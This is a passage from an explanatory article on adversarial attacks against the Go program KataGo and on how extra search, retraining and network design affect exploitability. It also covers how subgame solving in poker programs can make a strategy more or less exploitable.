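One possible reason is that KataGo may have dozens of moves that ignore the ring, and the search has to refute each of them separately. If the saving move has a very low probability, the search may reject most of these moves before trying it. A short trap means each rejection takes less computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of moves the search has to reject.

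Wang and colleagues also thought that the positions from high-search games were more complex, with more plausible moves to consider. Search would then need more computation even if the traps had not become longer.

### Other rings and other networks

All 21 positions come from one KataGo network and two versions of the same adversary. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about later attempts to defend Go programs, KataGo's creator, Wu, points out that rings differ in size, eyes, the number of liberties each group has, whether there is a ko, and many other ways. He argues that an adversary doesn't need to explore them all to win, so it will probably find one or two kinds that work and keep using them. The visit counts therefore apply to the kinds of ring this adversary used, and another kind could take much more search or much less.

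Other programs' networks misjudge rings too, but there are no comparable figures for how much they must search to correct the mistake. The amount of search needed also depends on the probability each network gives to the saving move, which could be quite different from KataGo's.

Since these experiments, KataGo has trained on more examples of rings, and Wu says in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that it now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. It may need little or no search to find the saving move in those positions. But Wu expects some unusual combinations to still fool it, and an adversary can look for them. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against a 2024 KataGo network that had practised on ring positions. This adversary won 56% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

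## Search added to networks trained against the attack

Neither training on ring positions nor longer searches had fully protected KataGo, but there was good reason to expect the two to work well together. In the earlier example, raising the saving move's probability from 0.1% to 1% would let the search try it after about 570 visits instead of 42,000. Retraining would only need to reduce the network's error enough for search to find the right move.

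Tseng and colleagues found that search at play time removes the exploits a network has been trained against, and some new ones. But the strongest new adversaries still won between 27% and 78% of their games at 65,536 visits.

### Three defences

The first defence is KataGo's own. Since December 2022, a small share of its practice games have started from hand-written ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. After five months, KataGo defended well against the original cyclic adversary. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the new network, and its win rate at 4,096 visits rose to 47%. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this practice.

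The second defence, the nine rounds of attack and defence mentioned earlier, started from the original KataGo network. In each round, the victim played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. This was a much larger share than KataGo's, and it made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both networks used 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games to the original, although it was still clearly superhuman.

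For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once. According to *Beyond the Board*, they hoped this would help it judge large rings. They trained the transformer from scratch on its own games, without any ring positions. It needs far more search than KataGo to play well, and they estimate it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

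### Attacks the network has practised against

In the nine-round experiment, search and retraining complemented each other well. Each new victim, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against its training adversary. The victims remained vulnerable when they used only a few visits. During the ninth round, the victim's win rate rose from 49% to 74% at eight visits and stayed around 97% at 300 visits.

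Those ninth-round figures somewhat overstate how well the combination works, because the adversary had trained only against victims that used at most 16 visits. The victims in other rounds also needed at least 16 visits to reliably beat the adversary they had trained against. Even with that much search, they rarely won every game, although an amateur would have beaten these adversaries with little trouble.

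KataGo's developer, Wu, also trained it against two attacks by adding positions from them to the training data in early 2024. One, a cyclic attack, won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and the same adversary won 3% against the May 2024 network at the same setting. The other, the gift attack, went from winning 91% of its games at 512 visits to losing all 200.

For comparison, giving the December 2023 network 16 times as much search reduced the cyclic adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%. A few months of training therefore did more against this attack than the extra search. Some of the gain may have come from KataGo's ordinary training over those months, but the adversary's win rate dropped sharply just when the new positions entered the training data.

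### New cyclic attacks at 65,536 visits

The adversaries in the next table trained against the defended networks themselves. All of them used 600 visits per move and won by capturing a ring.

| Defended network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

A fine-tuned version of the original adversary won 78% of its games against the vision transformer at 65,536 visits. The other networks play far better than the transformer for the same amount of search. The May 2024 network is superhuman at about 64 visits, and at 65,536 it was using roughly a thousand times as much search.

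If the adversaries played both colours equally often, exploitability at 65,536 visits is at least 0.56 for the transformer and at least 0.12 for the May 2024 network. The adversaries' other two win rates at 65,536 visits are below one half, so they give no lower bound above zero. However, wins by such weak players still suggest a specific flaw.

The May 2024 network did worse than the December 2023 network despite more training. Tseng and colleagues think this is because the adversary they trained against the December network had by chance learned a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. It nearly always formed the same shape inside the ring. A later adversary, called the big adversary because it forms larger rings, had never trained against the December network but won 35% of its games against it at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against that network won only 27%, although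 its fine-tuning took nearly four times as much computation. A low win rate at high visits can therefore result from chance in the attacker's training.

Pelrine's attempts to copy these attacks by hand support the same conclusion. Against the December network, he needed more than 20 tries to make the narrower attack work at 512 visits. With the big adversary's method, he won on his third try, at 4,096 visits. His commentary on the harder win in *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games, describes how he disguised the decisive move. The move filled one of the ring's liberties but also threatened a valuable capture elsewhere, so it looked like a natural move with another purpose. Even with 4,096 visits in that position, KataGo chose the wrong reply.

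Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of all to beat with a cyclic attack, even at 65,536 visits. He made sure the groups surrounding the ring had many liberties, so the transformer would have had to detect the danger early to escape.

More search can still correct the transformer's evaluation of an individual position. The researchers built a small ring on an 11 × 11 board in a position that Black is winning. The transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% with 512 visits and 6.5% with 2,048. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the transformer evaluated the position correctly with 512 visits. However, the adversary can look for rings that take much longer to evaluate.

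### The gift attack

Search stopped three of the new adversaries. The gift adversary is the most unusual of them because it doesn't use a ring. It gets KataGo to sacrifice two stones for nothing, which revives one of the adversary's dead groups.

Suppose KataGo is White and has surrounded a black group that has only one eye. The exchange goes as follows:

1. White has a single stone beside the black group and adds a second one next to it, although Black can now capture both. This is the gift.
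2. Black captures the two stones by playing one of its own.
3. White would normally recapture that one stone immediately. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before White added the second stone, and the positional superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position.
4. White has to play somewhere else, and Black uses its next turn to complete a second eye. The group is now permanently safe.

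The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves those rules forbid. Even if the recapture were legal, the gift would not help KataGo.

In one game that *Positional adversarial training* analyses, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It offered its first gift at move 206, which was harmless at the time. After the adversary made an eye at move 263, another gift would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo offered one at move 344, and the group was alive three moves later. The same thing happened on the other side of the board at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

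This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could reproduce the attack when KataGo did not search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. In those attempts he easily set up the shapes, but KataGo never played the "gift" move the attack depends on.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the gift attack works only if KataGo's search meets two conflicting conditions. The search must rate the gift highly enough for KataGo to play it, but must not examine what follows, even though the disaster is always only a few moves away. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo is likely to play one of those instead. Otherwise, the search will predict that the adversary accepts the gift, and so will find the problem. Meeting both conditions becomes harder as KataGo searches more. In a cyclic attack,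 the adversary can adapt to a longer search by putting more moves between the mistake and the capture.

### Two cyclic attacks that search stops

The other two adversaries attacked the final network from the nine-round experiment. The atari adversary is named for the many stones it leaves in atari, which means the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

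The adversary tricks the victim into building a ring with bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones separated by a one-space gap. A joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and then threatens to split a joint. When the victim connects, it fills one of the ring's last liberties. In a game described on *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the project, the victim made its fatal connection at move 222 and lost the whole ring at move 223. A search has to look only one move past this mistake to find the capture, which probably helps explain why eight times as many visits made such a difference.

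The stall adversary passes for its first few turns. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, it won 91.5% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Short traps don't obviously explain the drop, because the stall adversary's rings look much like the original adversary's, and its training started from that adversary's network, which already worked against long searches. Tseng and colleagues had expected this starting point to produce a stronger attack and were surprised that it failed at high visits.

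When their victims used 512 visits, all three adversaries searched slightly more, with 600, but that isn't why they won. They still won 13–29% of their games with no search of their own, and 55–91% with 64 visits.

The nine-round network can still be beaten at 4,096 visits, although the atari and stall adversaries failed there. The adversary from the final round, which had also trained against at most 512 visits, won 59% of its games against the network at 4,096. Testing with only the atari and stall adversaries would have made the network look safe.

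It is unclear why some attacks still work against longer searches and others don't. The three that failed had taken between about 1,400 and 2,400 GPU-days to train, counting the training of the networks they started from, while the three in the table had taken between about 3,700 and 7,300. More training may produce attacks that work better against longer searches. Chance may also matter a lot, because an adversary can spend its training refining the first trick that works. The atari adversary's progress had stalled, but the original adversary had gone a few hundred GPU-days with little progress before it suddenly improved.

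### Comparing the adversary with a copy of the victim

More search makes a program stronger against almost every opponent, so a fall in the adversary's win rate doesn't by itself show that search is good at fixing a weakness. To judge inference-compute robustness, Tseng and colleagues therefore compare the adversary with a copy of the victim held at a fixed number of visits. From a group of possible adversaries, they use the one against which the victim improves most slowly, since an attacker would choose that one.

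Against every defended network, the strongest adversaries kept a higher win rate than a copy of the network did, so the network needed more search to beat them than to beat its copy. Because the adversaries are poor Go players and the copy is an excellent one, the difference must come from a weakness in the network that search is slow to repair.

The big adversary won 75% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 56% against KataGo with 65,536. KataGo's training page estimates that doubling the program's speed, and therefore its visits in a given time, adds around 150–250 Elo points. At 150 points per doubling, a copy of KataGo limited to 512 visits would win about 7% of its games against the 4,096-visit version and about 0.2% against the 65,536-visit version. The gains probably shrink in very long searches, so the 0.2% figure may be too low.

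Win rates are awkward for comparing how fast search helps, because a fall from 99% to 98% halves a player's odds of winning while a fall from 51% to 50% barely changes them. Log-odds avoid this problem. For a win rate w, they are ln(w / (1 − w)), and a given difference in Elo points always corresponds to the same difference in log-odds. For the May 2024 network, the adversary's log-odds fell from ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 to ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24 over four doublings of KataGo's visits:

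(1.10 − 0.24) / 4 ≈ 0.21 per doubling

Tseng and colleagues do not calculate these rates, but the same arithmetic works for each pair of published win rates. The last row comes from converting the estimate of 150–250 Elo points.

| Victim and opponent | Victim's visits | Fall in opponent's log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, original adversary | 4,096 to 10 million | 0.23 |
| May 2024 KataGo, big adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 0.21 |
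| December 2023 KataGo, its cyclic adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 0.40 |
| Nine-round network, final-round adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 0.17 |
| Nine-round network, atari adversary | 512 to 4,096 | 1.5 |
| Nine-round network, stall adversary | 512 to 4,096 | 1.8 |
| KataGo, copy with fixed visits | several hundred | about 0.9 to 1.4 |

A rate of 0.21 means that each doubling of search reduces the adversary's odds of winning by about a fifth. Against the atari adversary, each doubling reduces them by nearly four-fifths. Part of this difference may come from the range of visits, since the atari and stall figures cover shorter searches, where extra visits usually help more. But the range can't explain the difference between the nine-round network's two rates in the table, 1.5 and 0.17, because at 4,096 visits one adversary had almost stopped winning while the other still won most of its games.

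Retraining lowered the best adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 97% to between 59% and 75%. Against the strongest attacks, search and retraining each seem to help, but retraining does not seem to have made further search more effective. Two of the three retrained networks improved with search about as slowly as the original, and the December network improved faster partly because the attack it faced was narrow.

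If the May 2024 network kept improving at 0.21 per doubling of visits, it would need another 22 or 23 doublings to cut its losses to 1%. Each move would then take about 4 × 10¹¹ visits, or more than four years at ten million visits an hour.

This number is extremely sensitive to small errors in the win rates, because it extends a line through two points across a range more than five times as long as the gap between them. If the true win rates were 80% and 51% instead of 75% and 56%, the answer would be about 900 million visits. If they were 70% and 61%, it would be about 10²⁰. The line could also bend, because the adversary's win rate might collapse, as the atari adversary's did, once KataGo searches past the end of the longest trap the adversary can set. But an attacker could also resume training the big adversary, which was still improving when the researchers stopped.

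### What the extra search costs

At ten million visits an hour, 4,096 visits per move take about 1.5 seconds and 65,536 take about 24. Over KataGo's 150 moves in a 300-move game, the total search time rises from under four minutes to about an hour. The longer search reduces the big adversary's win rate from 75% to 56%, and KataGo has to repeat it in every game.

The attacker needs to train an adversary only once, while the defender must search in every game. Fine-tuning the big adversary from an earlier cyclic adversary took 293 GPU-days. If the defender's hardware were about as fast as the V100 processors on which that figure is based, the hour-long searches would use as much computation after roughly 7,000 games. An attacker without the earlier adversary would need about 3,700 GPU-days in total, which is still 9% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. The extra search therefore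 takes much less computation than the attack for a defender who plays a few important games, but soon takes more for a public program that plays constantly.

Search also increases the computation an attacker needs, since the adversary has to train against a slower opponent. At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. But making the attack work at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computation, mainly because each practice game required more. Retraining had not made the network harder to exploit when it used a short search, but it seems to have done so when the search was longer.

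A defender could also use the computation for training instead of search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by the AlphaZero method and tested them with different amounts of search. On a 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well. At that rate, raising KataGo's visits 16-fold, from 4,096 to 65,536, would strengthen it about as much as ten times the training.

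Against an attack the defender already knows, targeted training is much more efficient than Jones's rate implies. Training the victim in all nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, 1.3% of the computation used to train the original network, and was enough for it to beat each earlier adversary with a modest search. Jones's rate applies to general playing strength across all kinds of positions, while training on rings concentrates on one weakness. Jones points out that search has a similar advantage over ordinary training, because it only has to improve the move in the current position.

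Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to finding the attacks. The adversaries in the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days to train, 18 times as much as the victims. Search doesn't require the defender to know the attack in advance, but each doubling of search adds very little protection against the strongest cyclic adversaries.

Jones also found that a given network's strength follows an S-shaped curve as its search increases, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. The Hex experiments used at most 512 positions per search and did not involve adversaries, so they can't show where KataGo is on such a curve. The plateau they found is still another reason to distrust a straight-line extrapolation to 4 × 10¹¹ visits.

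### A mixed network and KataGo since 2024

A network's design may still affect how well it judges rings, even though the vision transformer was defeated. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes ResTNet, a mostly convolutional network with transformer layers placed at regular intervals. The paper compares a version with ten blocks of layers to a purely convolutional network of the same depth, both trained on the same million games between strong human players.

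Ju and colleagues took 24 positions that already contained a ring from games the original cyclic adversary had played against KataGo. Each network then played on against that adversary 30 times from every position. The adversary won 70.4% of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.9% of its 720 games against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted much more accurately which player would end up owning the stones in the ring. Both networks were trained on the same games, so the change of design must have helped.

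But nobody in this experiment trained a new adversary against ResTNet. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also looked robust at first, losing only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits. It then lost 78% to a fine-tuned version of that adversary, despite using 128 times as much search. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. ResTNet's 23.9% isn't directly comparable with the transformer's 2.5%, because ResTNet faced a harder test in which a ring was already on the board. In both cases, though, the attacker had not yet adapted to the network.

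The May 2024 network in these experiments has 18 blocks of layers. KataGo released its first network with a 28-block design that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack that design because their software would have needed modifying to run it. In April 2026, KataGo added a 40-block network that a contributor and the company ZhiziGo had trained. By July 2026 it was the strongest network with a reliable rating, and KataGo had started using it to generate practice games.

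These networks play better at the same number of visits, and the main series has had two more years of training. No win rate appears to have been published for an adversary trained against any KataGo network released after May 2024, with or without long searches. The networks' greater ordinary strength is poor evidence of whether they can resist such an adversary, because both the vision transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as they grew stronger during training.

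## Why search in poker can make a player easier to exploit

More search made KataGo harder to exploit, though sometimes the benefit grew very slowly. A poker program, however, can search the entire rest of a hand without error and still be easier to exploit than if it had not searched. This happens because the players cannot see each other's cards. A Go program can find the best move from the current position alone, but in poker the right response to a bet also depends on what the opponent could have won by playing differently earlier in the hand.

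Poker programs that search usually start with a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that their developers compute in advance. No-limit hold'em is too large to solve directly, so the developers solve a simplified version that allows only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. During play, the program computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of the game, called a subgame. Researchers call this subgame solving. A subgame starts from what both players know (the bets so far and the cards on the table), so it includes every pair of hands they might hold.

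### The Coin Toss game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to show why a player cannot solve a subgame in isolation. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. She can sell the coin, gaining 0.5 if it landed heads and losing 0.5 if it landed tails. Or she can play, and player 2 then guesses how it landed. She loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The game is zero-sum, and the subgame is player 2's guess.

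Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability q. If player 1 plays, she wins on average

with heads: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

with tails: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

She compares these amounts with the 0.5 or −0.5 that she would get by selling, and takes whichever is higher. Her best average over many coins is

½ · max(0.5, 1 − 2q) + ½ · max(−0.5, 2q − 1) = |q − ¼|

Player 1 can always average zero by selling every coin, and player 2 can hold her to zero with q = ¼, so the value of the game is 0. Player 2's exploitability is therefore also |q − ¼|. If player 2 guesses heads half the time, player 2 can lose an average of 0.25, because player 1 can sell every heads for 0.5 and break even by playing every tails. If player 2 always guesses heads, the average loss can reach 0.75, because player 1 still sells every heads for 0.5 and now wins 1 with every tails.

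Now suppose player 2 treats the guess as a game of its own and assumes that heads and tails are equally likely. Player 1's average from playing is then

½ · (1 − 2q) + ½ · (2q − 1) = 0

for every q. All strategies look equally good, so the calculation cannot tell the best one from one that concedes 0.75. The fifty-fifty belief is not at fault. A perfect player 1 plays heads and tails equally often, so it is the correct belief about her. The calculation fails because it leaves out the value of selling. If selling cost her 0.5 with heads and earned her 0.5 with tails, the subgame would look exactly the same, but player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time.

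### Unsafe subgame solving

The simplest way to solve a subgame is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. The program works out how likely each of her hands is under that assumption, then finds the best strategy for the rest of the game. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving because nothing limits how exploitable the result can be.

Brown and Sandholm give Coin Toss a deliberately poor blueprint. Player 1 plays three-quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 the same payoff as a wrong guess. Player 1's best response to player 2's strategy is to sell when the coin lands heads and play when it lands tails, which earns her 0.5 on average.

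If player 1 follows the blueprint, the probability that she has heads when she plays is

(½ · ¾) / (½ · ¾ + ½ · ½) = 0.6

so unsafe solving has player 2 always guess heads. This works well against the player 1 in the blueprint, who now loses an average of 0.2 each time she plays. But she can switch to playing only tails, and player 2 has no way to see that she has done so. Her average then rises to 0.75. Search has stopped player 2 from forfeiting and has solved the subgame exactly, yet it has raised player 2's exploitability from 0.5 to 0.75. More computation would produce the same answer.

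Unsafe solving can fail even when the blueprint is perfect. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first, in secret. If player 2's solver assumes that player 1 picks each hand a third of the time, every reply averages zero, so the solver may return "always rock". Player 1 can then switch to paper. The same problem appeared in Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards, when Burch and colleagues discarded the second betting round of an almost perfect strategy and solved it again during play. With an unsafe method, exploitability levelled off at around 0.08 chips per hand, even after up to 6.4 million solver iterations, whereas with their own safe method it kept falling towards zero.

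Unsafe solving often works well in practice, and it made most of the poker strategies that Brown and Sandholm tested less exploitable. But a program cannot determine from the subgame alone whether unsafe solving will make its strategy more exploitable.

### Giving the opponent the option to decline

Burch and colleagues make subgame solving safe with a method called re-solving. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program first calculates the most she could win on average by taking that hand into the subgame against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, these old values are 0 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The program then solves a modified version of the subgame, which researchers call a gadget game:

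1. Chance deals the opponent a hand, with the probabilities that would apply if she had always tried to reach this subgame. Her actual earlier strategy plays no part, so heads and tails are equally likely in Coin Toss.
2. She looks at her hand and either declines, which ends the game and pays her the old value, or enters the subgame.
3. If she enters, the rest of the game proceeds under the normal rules.

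The program uses its own half of the solution in the real game and throws away the opponent's half.

The opponent can get at least the old values by declining with every hand, and the program can keep her from getting more by following the blueprint. In the solution, therefore, no hand is worth more to her inside the subgame than before. A best-response calculation works backwards through the game, so if none of her values at the start of the subgame has gone up, her total for the whole game cannot have gone up either. This means the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, however she has actually played.

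Always guessing heads would fail this test, because tails would then be worth 1 in the subgame instead of 0.5. If player 2 guesses heads with probability h and tails with probability t, and forfeits otherwise, the two conditions are

heads: 1 − 2h ≤ 0, so h ≥ ½

tails: 1 − 2t ≤ 0.5, so t ≥ ¼

Any strategy that meets both is a valid solution. The blueprint, including its forfeits, is one of them, so re-solving may not improve on it. Brown and Sandholm explain that re-solving was originally meant to save memory, because a program could store the opponent's values for each subgame and rebuild the full strategy only when needed.

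The guarantee also assumes exact values and an exact solution. With approximate ones, Burch and colleagues prove that exploitability rises by at most

(n − 1) · ε_S + ε_R

where n is the number of hands the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame. ε_S is the most that she could have gained, with any hand, by improving her play against the original strategy, and ε_R is the exploitability of the new strategy within the gadget game. Running the solver for longer reduces only ε_R. In hold'em, n can be more than a thousand, so in the worst case even small errors in the stored values add up to a large one.

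### Maxmargin and reach subgame solving

*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, by Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, introduced a stricter method called maxmargin. A hand's margin is the amount by which its value to the opponent falls, and the program makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In Coin Toss, the margins are 2h − 1 for heads and 2t − ½ for tails, where h and t are the probabilities that player 2 guesses heads and tails. Both margins equal ¼ when h is 5/8 and t is 3/8.

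Like re-solving, maxmargin never makes the player more exploitable than the blueprint. It also guarantees an improvement if every best response enters the subgame with some hand that has a positive margin. In Coin Toss, player 1's best response enters the subgame with tails, which comes up half the time, so player 2's exploitability falls by ½ · ¼, from 0.5 to 0.375.

Neither method can find player 2's best strategy, which is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails otherwise. (One passage in Brown and Sandholm's paper reverses these probabilities.) That strategy raises the value of playing heads from 0 to 0.5, and both methods forbid any increase. The increase does no harm, because player 1 can already get 0.5 by selling. If she plays heads against the blueprint instead, she gives up 0.5, which Brown and Sandholm call a gift. Their method, reach subgame solving, lets the value of playing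 heads rise by the amount of the gift. Player 2 can then defend less against heads and more against tails, so the best strategy is allowed. But reach solving does not always find it. When combined with maxmargin, it has player 2 guess heads and tails equally often.

The table shows what player 2 does after each method and how much player 1 can then win on average, which is player 2's exploitability.

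| Player 2's method | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Forfeits | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | up to 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reach solving with maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Best possible | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The program must count gifts carefully, because it solves whichever subgame the opponent enters. If selling led to its own subgame, solving it might cut the value of selling heads from 0.5 to 0.25, which would halve the gift.

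The program could also count the same gift twice. Suppose playing leads with equal probability to one of two identical subgames, and both players can see which. In either subgame alone, player 2 could let player 1 win 1 with heads, because player 1 reaches that subgame only half the time and so gains 0.5 on average. If player 2 does this in both subgames, player 1 earns 1 by playing with heads, twice what she could get by selling. Brown and Sandholm therefore share each gift between subgames and count only the part that must still exist after all of them are solved. With these precautions, the guaranteed improvement is at least as large as under maxmargin.

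A larger guaranteed improvement does not always mean a less exploitable strategy. In the table, re-solving can produce 0.25 where maxmargin produces 0.375. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses examples like this to dispute the common belief that maxmargin is strictly better. The paper proves that every maxmargin solution is also a re-solving solution, and shows that in some games the best re-solving solution is better than every maxmargin solution.

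A gadget game can have infinitely many solutions that are equally good within it but not in the full game, and an ordinary solver may return any of them. Kubíček and colleagues therefore require the opponent to take each of her options at the start of the gadget game with at least a tiny probability. In Coin Toss, this rules out forfeiting, which doesn't lower player 2's payoff in the gadget game as long as player 1 always declines. In their tests on standard benchmark games, the change sometimes cut exploitability by more than half and needed little extra computation.

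### A bet that the blueprint does not include

A blueprint with only a few bet sizes doesn't specify how to respond to any other bet. Programs used to round such bets, treating $101 as $100, for example. With nested subgame solving, the program builds a new subgame that starts right after the actual bet, solves it, and adds the result to its blueprint. It repeats this each time the opponent makes another bet that the blueprint lacks.

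The program needs old values for the opponent's hands to build the gadget game, but the blueprint has none for this unexpected bet. Brown and Sandholm instead use an estimate of the most she could have won with each hand by sticking to the bets in the blueprint. They aim to make the unexpected bet no more profitable for her than those bets.

Safety now depends on the estimates. For maxmargin, in games where every action is public, Brown and Sandholm prove that

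exploitability ≤ e* + 2Δ

where e* is the lowest exploitability the program could reach by changing its play only in the subgames, and Δ is the largest error in the estimated values. If the estimates are bad, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint.

In practice, estimates usually gave better results than the strictly safe values, because even a rough blueprint can produce good estimates. For example, in one small form of hold'em, perfect play earns the second player about 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A simplified version only 0.02% as large as the full game gave an estimate of 35, even though its strategy for the first player could be beaten by 112.

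Treating an estimate as an exact limit can also lead to poor choices. Suppose the opponent has two possible hands, worth an estimated 1 and 10 to her. A strict method would choose values of 0.99 and 9.99 over 1.01 and 0, because the second option raises one value slightly. Brown and Sandholm let the payoff for declining vary randomly around the estimate, by roughly as much as the estimate might be wrong. An increase of 0.01 then hardly matters, so the program chooses the large reduction.

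Unsafe solving cannot start from the unexpected bet, because the blueprint doesn't give the probability of each hand after a bet it never makes. The program has to start before the bet instead, which makes the subgame larger. If the opponent's first action is unexpected, the program has to recompute its strategy for the whole game.

### Why correct values are not enough

The methods described so far solve the subgame to the end of the hand. Early in a hand this takes too much computation, so the program must stop at some depth and estimate the value of each situation there. Such a search goes wrong in Go when the value network makes the same mistake throughout a subtree, but in games with hidden information it can go wrong even when every value is correct.

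*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows how search can make a player exploitable, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player picks scissors. The best strategy is to pick rock and paper 40% of the time each, and scissors 20%. Suppose player 1 chooses first, in secret, and searches only her own move. Against an opponent who plays this strategy, all three moves are worth 0, so the search cannot distinguish between them and may settle on always playing rock. The opponent can then win every time by playing paper.

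The zeros are correct only while the opponent plays the 40–40–20 mix, and she has no reason to keep playing it if player 1 always plays rock. In chess or Go, a program can choose a move using only the value of each position under perfect play, because the opponent's best reply depends only on the position in front of her. In this game, those values are not enough, because her best reply depends on how likely she thinks each of player 1's possible moves was.

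### DeepStack's bound

One remedy is to make the value of a situation depend on these probabilities. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) does this for no-limit hold'em. Its value network uses the size of the pot, the cards on the table and both players' ranges to estimate how much each hand is worth to each player. A player's range gives the probability of each hand they might hold. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, such a network would give always playing rock a value of −1 instead of 0.

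DeepStack solves its subgames with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). On each iteration, CFR goes through the tree and shifts each player's strategy towards the actions that would have done better on earlier iterations. The average of these strategies approaches one that nobody can exploit. Because the ranges change between iterations, DeepStack has to run its value network again on each one.

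DeepStack has no blueprint and instead uses continual re-solving. *Student of Games*, a 2021 paper on a learning method for games with and without hidden information, describes this as the hidden-information counterpart of ordinary game search. Each time DeepStack has to act, it solves a gadget game from the current situation, plays one action and discards the strategy. It keeps only its own range and a list of the opponent's values, one for each hand she might hold. After its own action or a new card, it replaces the list with values from the latest solution. After the opponent's action, it leaves both the range and the list unchanged, so it never has to round her bet or assume anything about how she chose it.

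Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the value network's error is always below ε, and CFR runs for T iterations at each decision, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Running four times as many iterations halves k₂/√T but leaves k₁ε as it was. Suppose k₁ε is 0.05 and k₂ is 1. The limit is then 0.15 after 100 iterations, 0.06 after 10,000 and 0.051 after a million. However long the program runs, the theorem never guarantees less than 0.05. This is an upper limit, so the true exploitability may be lower, but a better guarantee requires a more accurate network or a search that relies on it less.

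The formula resembles the one for averaging in Go, where more visits reduce the random part of the error but not the part that all the evaluations share. A Go search can eventually reach the end of the game, however, while more iterations of CFR only solve the same depth-limited tree more precisely. To depend less on the network, a poker program has to extend the tree. DeepStack does this in the last two of the four betting rounds, where it searches to the end of the hand. Even there, the list of opponent values comes from earlier searches, which did use the network.

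In practice, DeepStack does not meet the theorem's conditions. Limiting how far ahead it searches cuts the subgame from about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷, which is still far too many. The program therefore considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, which leaves about 10⁷. Moravčík and colleagues state that this step voids the guarantee. Running more iterations does not restore the guarantee, because it does not add the missing bets to the tree.

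The network's accuracy is also hard to relate to ε. Moravčík and colleagues report its average loss on randomly generated situations, while the theorem requires a limit on the error of every value the search uses. The average loss can be low even if the network is badly wrong in a few situations that an opponent could steer towards. But the reported loss may also overstate the error, because a poker situation can have several correct solutions with different values for individual hands.

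DeepStack also saves iterations with a shortcut that partly returns to unsafe solving. When it acts first in a betting round, its gadget game forces the opponent to enter the subgame 90% of the time, with a hand drawn from an estimate of her range. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

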